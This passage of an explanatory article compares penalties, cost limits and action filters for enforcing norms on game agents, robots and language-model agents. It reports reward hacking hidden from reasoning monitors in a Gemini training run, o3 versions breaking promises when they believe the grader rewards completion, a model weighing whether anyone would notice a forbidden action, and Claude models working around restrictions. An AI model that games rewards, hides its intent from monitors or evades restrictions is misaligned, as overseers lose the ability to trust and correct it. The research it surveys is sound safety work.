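| Both | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 | 90.4% | 1,204 | 0.021 |

In the small maze, each method made up for the other's weakness. Combining them left one violation in 1,000 games, caused by a collision at a power pellet.

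The combined agent scored slightly more than the agent without norms, although it could not collect points for ghosts. A restriction cannot raise the best possible return, so the agent without norms must either have failed to learn the best policy or have discounted a later win too heavily. Measuring how much a norm lowers the score is hard when the baseline agent has not learned to play well.

In the larger maze, the scores of the three normative designs are within 25 points of each other. Neufeld concludes that training with norms (34 ghosts in 1,000 games) prevents more violations than the supervisor (43), but that difference could easily be chance. The difference between the combined design (21) and the supervisor alone is more convincing.

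The two agents also handled permissions differently. When Neufeld allowed Pac-Man to eat blue ghosts in the larger maze, the supervised agent ate 0.83 of them per game and no orange ones, while the agent trained with the norms kept avoiding both colours. The trained agent could not learn to tell them apart because its inputs gave the number of nearby ghosts but not their colour, which the supervisor's labels included. After Neufeld added colour to the inputs, the trained agent ate 0.81 blue ghosts per game and scored 1,424 points, compared with 1,351 for the supervised agent, but it also ate 20 orange ghosts in 1,000 games.

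### Robots with a cost limit

None of these Pac-Man studies tests a limit on violations. The evidence on limits comes from safe reinforcement learning. The best-known benchmark in that field is Safety Gym, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei released at OpenAI in 2019. Simulated robots drive to goals, press buttons or push boxes on a floor with hazards, and unsafe contact adds to a cost that is tracked separately from the reward.

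Ray and colleagues set a limit of 25 violations per episode. Agents that learned from the task reward alone earned the most reward and far exceeded the limit. Agents trained with a Lagrange multiplier came close to the limit but earned less. Constrained Policy Optimization, which should have stayed near the limit throughout training, exceeded it by more than the Lagrange multiplier agents did.

In later work, Zhang and colleagues made such violations less frequent with their update rule, and Wendl and colleagues avoided them in simulation by starting from a cautious policy.

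These results don't show whether limits work better than the methods tested in Pac-Man. An unguided Pac-Man, with 3.7 violations per game, would easily meet a limit of 25. Violations are also counted differently, since a robot that stands in a hazard for ten steps is counted ten times, while eating a ghost is counted once.

A multiplier would still be a natural alternative to the penalty search in Pac-Man, because it needs only one training run. For the hungry and vegan norms, a designer could set limits of 0.05 hungry violations and 1.1 ghosts eaten per game, which the PPO agent has already achieved. It is uncertain whether a multiplier would find such a policy, because the two penalties work against each other and the hungry penalty comes late.

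The closest robot comparison for blocking is the obstacle test by Yang and colleagues, in which adding a filter to a penalty clearly helped only while the filter stayed on.

### Violations during training

The Pac-Man tables count violations only after training. Safety Gym's creators proposed also reporting the average cost over all of training, but studies of norms rarely report a similar measure. One exception is Varricchione and colleagues' comparison of masks and restraining bolts on the party robot.

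The omission can change which method looks better. Suppose a penalty agent eats 500 ghosts while it learns and 0.009 per game afterwards. An agent with policy fixes eats 0.19 per game, but the norm arrived after its training, so none of the ghosts it ate while learning were violations. The penalty agent has the lower total only after

500 ÷ (0.19 − 0.009) ≈ 2,800 games

If each of the 500 agents in a penalty search also ate 500 ghosts, the figure would rise to about 1.4 million games. The number of ghosts per agent is invented, because Neufeld and colleagues do not report how many their agents ate during training.

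If the agents learn in a simulator, the penalty agent does better from its first real game. If a robot learns among people, violations during training also count, so a method that blocks violations from the first step has an advantage. None of the Pac-Man tables can show this advantage.

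## Do penalties and hard limits work the same way for language-model agents?

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The state is the conversation so far, and the action is the model's response. Nobody can write down a reward for every possible response, so developers usually train a second network, the reward model, on people's choices between pairs of responses. They then train the language model to give responses that the reward model scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

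A language-model agent can also run code, transfer money or steer a robot arm by writing a tool call, which is text that a program carries out. A designer can put a norm in the reward, in a limit on expected harm, or in a filter on tool calls.

### Adding rule scores to the reward

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, split a policy on unsafe requests into yes-or-no statements about a response, such as "refuses the request" or "uses judgmental language". Another language model, the grader, estimates the probability φ that each statement is true. Each statement has a weight w, and the training reward is

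total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Suppose a user asks for help with a crime. With invented scores, the sum could look like this:

| Response | Helpfulness score | Rule score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives full instructions | 4 | −6 | −2 |
| Refuses and scolds the user | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Refuses politely | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

The instructions score 3.5 points higher than a polite refusal on helpfulness, so by the same break-even condition, the rules must favour the refusal by more than 3.5 points. Mu and colleagues used a program to fit the weights instead of choosing them by hand. They generated sample responses whose correct order they knew from the policy, and the program fitted the weights so that the totals matched that order. This doesn't guarantee the right order for responses unlike the samples.

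The grader takes the place of the labelling function, and its accuracy depended heavily on its size. The largest of four graders judged 93.6% of the statements correctly, the second smallest 68.1%, and the smallest 43.8%, which is worse than chance. If a grader errs equally often in both directions, a penalty has to be more than about 1.15 times the gain from a violation with the largest grader and 2.8 times with the second smallest, while no penalty would work with the smallest.

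The model trained with rules scored 97.1 out of 100 on a measure that combines safety with usefulness, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human safety judgments. The two were about equally safe, but the model trained with rules refused fewer harmless requests.

### A separate limit on harm

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) scored harm separately from reward. Crowdworkers ranked pairs of responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They also labeled each response safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and unsafe otherwise. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a cost model, which gives harmful responses a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost.

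Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less. Because that is difficult to ensure with reinforcement learning, they limited the average cost and adjusted a Lagrange multiplier during training. This relaxes the norm more than a limit on the number of violations would, because a very harmless response can offset a harmful one. For example, nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +9 have an average cost of zero. The method includes a safety margin, which lowers the permitted average but doesn't prevent this offsetting.

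More recent methods change different parts of this design. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one successor that replaces the limit on the average with a guarantee that holds with high confidence, and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method leaves the trained model unchanged and weighs reward against cost while the model generates a response. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty instead of an adjustable multiplier, and *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the original method to models that also process images. According to *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), Safe RLHF takes a lot of memory because it has to train three models.

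Developers can also teach norms without any reward. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* attributes much of the safety behaviour of Gemini models to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. A model trained this way can follow a norm without first breaking it and incurring a penalty.

### Penalising what a detector sees

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check this text for signs of cheating. One form of cheating is the "reward hack", which earns reward without doing the task properly, for example with code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacks accidentally applied to the written reasoning too.

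Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, open mentions of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those signs track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The model would have mentioned 80 of those 126, down from 89 of the original 100, and left 46 unmentioned, up from 11. Shortcuts would have seemed to fall slightly to someone who relied on the reasoning, and sharply to someone who counted suspicious words.

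In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop discussing them. The evidence that it also caused the additional shortcuts is weaker, since the quoted passage gives no comparison for those. The run was also small, and Google did not use it for any released model.

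With the parking fine, the chance of detection depended on the enforcer. Here it also depends on what the model writes. Suppose a shortcut gains 10 points and the penalty is 30. The detector catches 90% of the shortcuts that the model mentions and 10% of those it doesn't:

| Behaviour | Gain | Expected penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the task properly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take a shortcut and mention it | 10 | 27 | −17 |
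| Take a shortcut silently | 10 | 3 | 7 |

The penalty deters the model from mentioning the shortcut but not from taking it. To deter the model from taking the shortcut without mentioning it, the penalty would have to exceed 100, or 200 if the detector also flagged 5% of honest solutions. A larger penalty also strengthens the incentive not to mention the shortcut.

An earlier OpenAI study, *CoT Monitoring*, found that light training against such a detector could improve behaviour, but too much taught models to hide their intent while still cheating.

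*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* offers an explanation. Training makes reasoning harder to monitor when the reward for the text conflicts with what the model needs to write to do well on the task. In one example, a length penalty led a model that had to track coin flips to use abbreviations that readers couldn't reliably interpret. Rewards that didn't conflict with the task left the reasoning readable. Google's run had this kind of conflict if the shortcuts still earned task reward.

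Google cites the run as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Developers can still use that reasoning to investigate a model and penalise only its actions.

### Learning what the grader rewards

A model that always behaves well under a grader may have learned the norm, or it may have learned to do whatever the grader rewards. Its behavior is the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards compliance. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two possibilities by changing what models believed about their grader.

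Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party preferred, so the models had no example of bad behaviour to imitate.

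In the test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

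The first column shows that the model's honesty depended largely on what it believed the grader wanted. Before it read any documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as in the first column, so the belief that honesty would be rewarded explains most of the difference between the columns. A tester who saw only the second column would instead conclude that more training had made the model more honest.

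Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern in a test where the model could falsify reports. They also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models followed the grader's supposed preference more strongly as training went on. Their choices changed much less when the documents described a disagreement between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, so training had not simply made the models more responsive to anything they read. The trend was clear in some tests and mixed in others, and the models had not been released.

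Training the open model gpt-oss-120b to take shortcuts strengthened its tendency to code in the style the grader preferred. A version that other researchers had trained this way shifted towards that style by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

OpenAI has also published reasoning in which a model, told not to use code, considered whether there was any penalty for using it and whether anyone would notice. The model was making the calculation behind the break-even condition during the task. Unlike a Q-learning agent, a language model can reason about penalties it has only read about. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make such traits more common.

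### Checking a tool call before it runs

A filter on tool calls doesn't depend on why the model proposes an action. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduced a small language for writing such filters. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. One rule for a household robot looks like this:

- **Trigger:** the agent is about to pour something.
- **Check:** the target is not on a list of things that may get wet.
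- **Response:** stop.

Suppose someone tells the robot to fill a mug with water and pour it onto a laptop:

1. The language model plans to find the mug, fill it, pick it up, find the laptop and pour.
2. The first four actions don't trigger the rule, so the robot carries them out.
3. The model proposes to pour. AgentSpec intercepts the action before the robot moves.
4. The program looks up the laptop. It isn't on the list, so the condition holds.
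5. The program ends the task.

If the target is a houseplant, which is on the list, the robot pours. Other rules require the user to confirm an action, substitute a different action or prompt the model to reconsider. For example, a rule for a banking agent requires confirmation before any transfer to someone outside the family.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, the robot carried out up to 79% of hazardous tasks without the rules, depending on the type of hazard, and none with them. The rules also lowered its success rate on safe tasks from 58.6% to 54.3%.

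The researchers also gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions. It tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs. Of the rest, 58 came from two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the requested flaw. Excluding these, the rules flagged 91% of the programs. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 harmless ones run, so about one flag in six was a false alarm.

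Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the tests, so these results are for known dangers. They also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules, which caught 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios. Some of o1's rules were too narrow. One protected only the files named in the examples, and another didn't cover putting a kettle full of wine on a stove. Others were too broad, including one that banned pouring altogether.

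Checking a condition took less than 3 milliseconds on average, while the agents needed 10 to 25 seconds for a task. Asking a person or another language model takes much longer.

### Rules taken from a policy document

Many company policies contain conditions that a simple program can't check, such as whether a message reveals private information. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses language models to help check them. One model extracts rules from policy documents and translates them into temporal logic. When an agent proposes an action, other models and tools decide which conditions in the relevant rules are true, and a program then works out which rules the action would break.

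Breaking a rule doesn't always lead to a block. Chen and colleagues give each rule a weight and compare the probability of the action with the probability of not acting. Breaking a heavier rule lowers the action's probability more. If an action breaks one rule with a weight of 2, the probabilities are 12% for acting and 88% for not acting, a difference of −76 points. With a weight of 0.5, they are 38% and 62%, a difference of −24 points. If the designer tolerates differences down to −30 points, the system blocks the first action and allows the second.

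ShieldAgent therefore filters actions like a shield, but weighs violations like a penalty. Chen and colleagues chose this design because some extracted rules are inaccurate, so treating all of them as absolute can cause many false alarms. Their comparison on web tasks, in which an attacker had tampered with the agent's memory, shows the problem:

| Method | Correct verdicts | False alarms | Time per task |
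|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a model about the whole policy at once | 73.3% | 7.6% | 6 seconds |
| Ask about each rule, and block if any is broken | 82.0% | 18.1% | 75 seconds |
| ShieldAgent | 90.4% | 5.6% | 31 seconds |

The second method needed about 27 questions per task. If each question concerns one rule and the errors are independent, an error rate of 0.7% per question is enough to produce false alarms on 18% of safe tasks.

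ShieldAgent raised false alarms on 4.8% of safe tasks and identified 90.1% of the broken rules, averaged over two kinds of attack. Even a 4.8% false alarm rate could be a nuisance where violations are rare. If 10 of every 1,000 tasks break a policy and the system catches nine of them, it also raises about 48 false alarms, so about five out of six alarms are false.

Chen and colleagues also ran ShieldAgent alongside a working web agent on six sites. The share of the agent's completed tasks that complied with policy rose from 45% to 64% on average across the sites, so over a third still broke a policy. Compliance rose from 22.8% to 50.7% on the software platform GitLab and from 67.9% to 80.5% on a map site. In this test, ShieldAgent gave the agent feedback so that it could adjust its behaviour, which is a weaker intervention than blocking the action.

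### Where the comparison with shields breaks down

A shield for Pac-Man can check all five of his actions, but a language-model agent writes its actions as text. Countless different programs can delete the same file, so a rule that lists forbidden commands will miss some. A rule that lists permitted actions, like the rule about pouring, also covers cases its author never thought of, but it blocks harmless actions that are missing from the list.

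No one has an exact model of the internet or of a company's computer systems either. Without one, a program can't compute the safe set, so it can't identify which permitted actions will make a violation unavoidable. This doesn't matter in the laptop example, because the robot can still put the mug down at the last moment. But suppose a rule forbids sending customer data outside the company, and the agent saves the data in a folder that automatically copies its contents to a partner firm. If the rule covers only outgoing messages, it won't prevent this. The designer has to foresee the problem and write another rule, much as the author of a hand-written mask has to work out the car's stopping distance.

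The third difference is that a game supplies the labels that rules are checked against, whereas a language model has to infer them from text. In ShieldAgent, a model decides whether a message contains private information, and then a program checks the rule. The check can prove that the verdict follows from the labels, but not that the labels are correct. The model can misread a message or be fooled by a misleading one, and the text it judges may even come from the agent that ShieldAgent is supposed to restrain.

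Unlike a moving car, a language-model agent can usually stop without causing harm. It is therefore less likely to end up in a normative deadlock, although stopping halfway through a set of payments could also break a norm. But these agents don't always stop by themselves. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its Claude models had taken unintended actions during evaluations and internal use, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that can stop the model in some of its test environments. If the classifier detects an attempt to get out of the environment, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.
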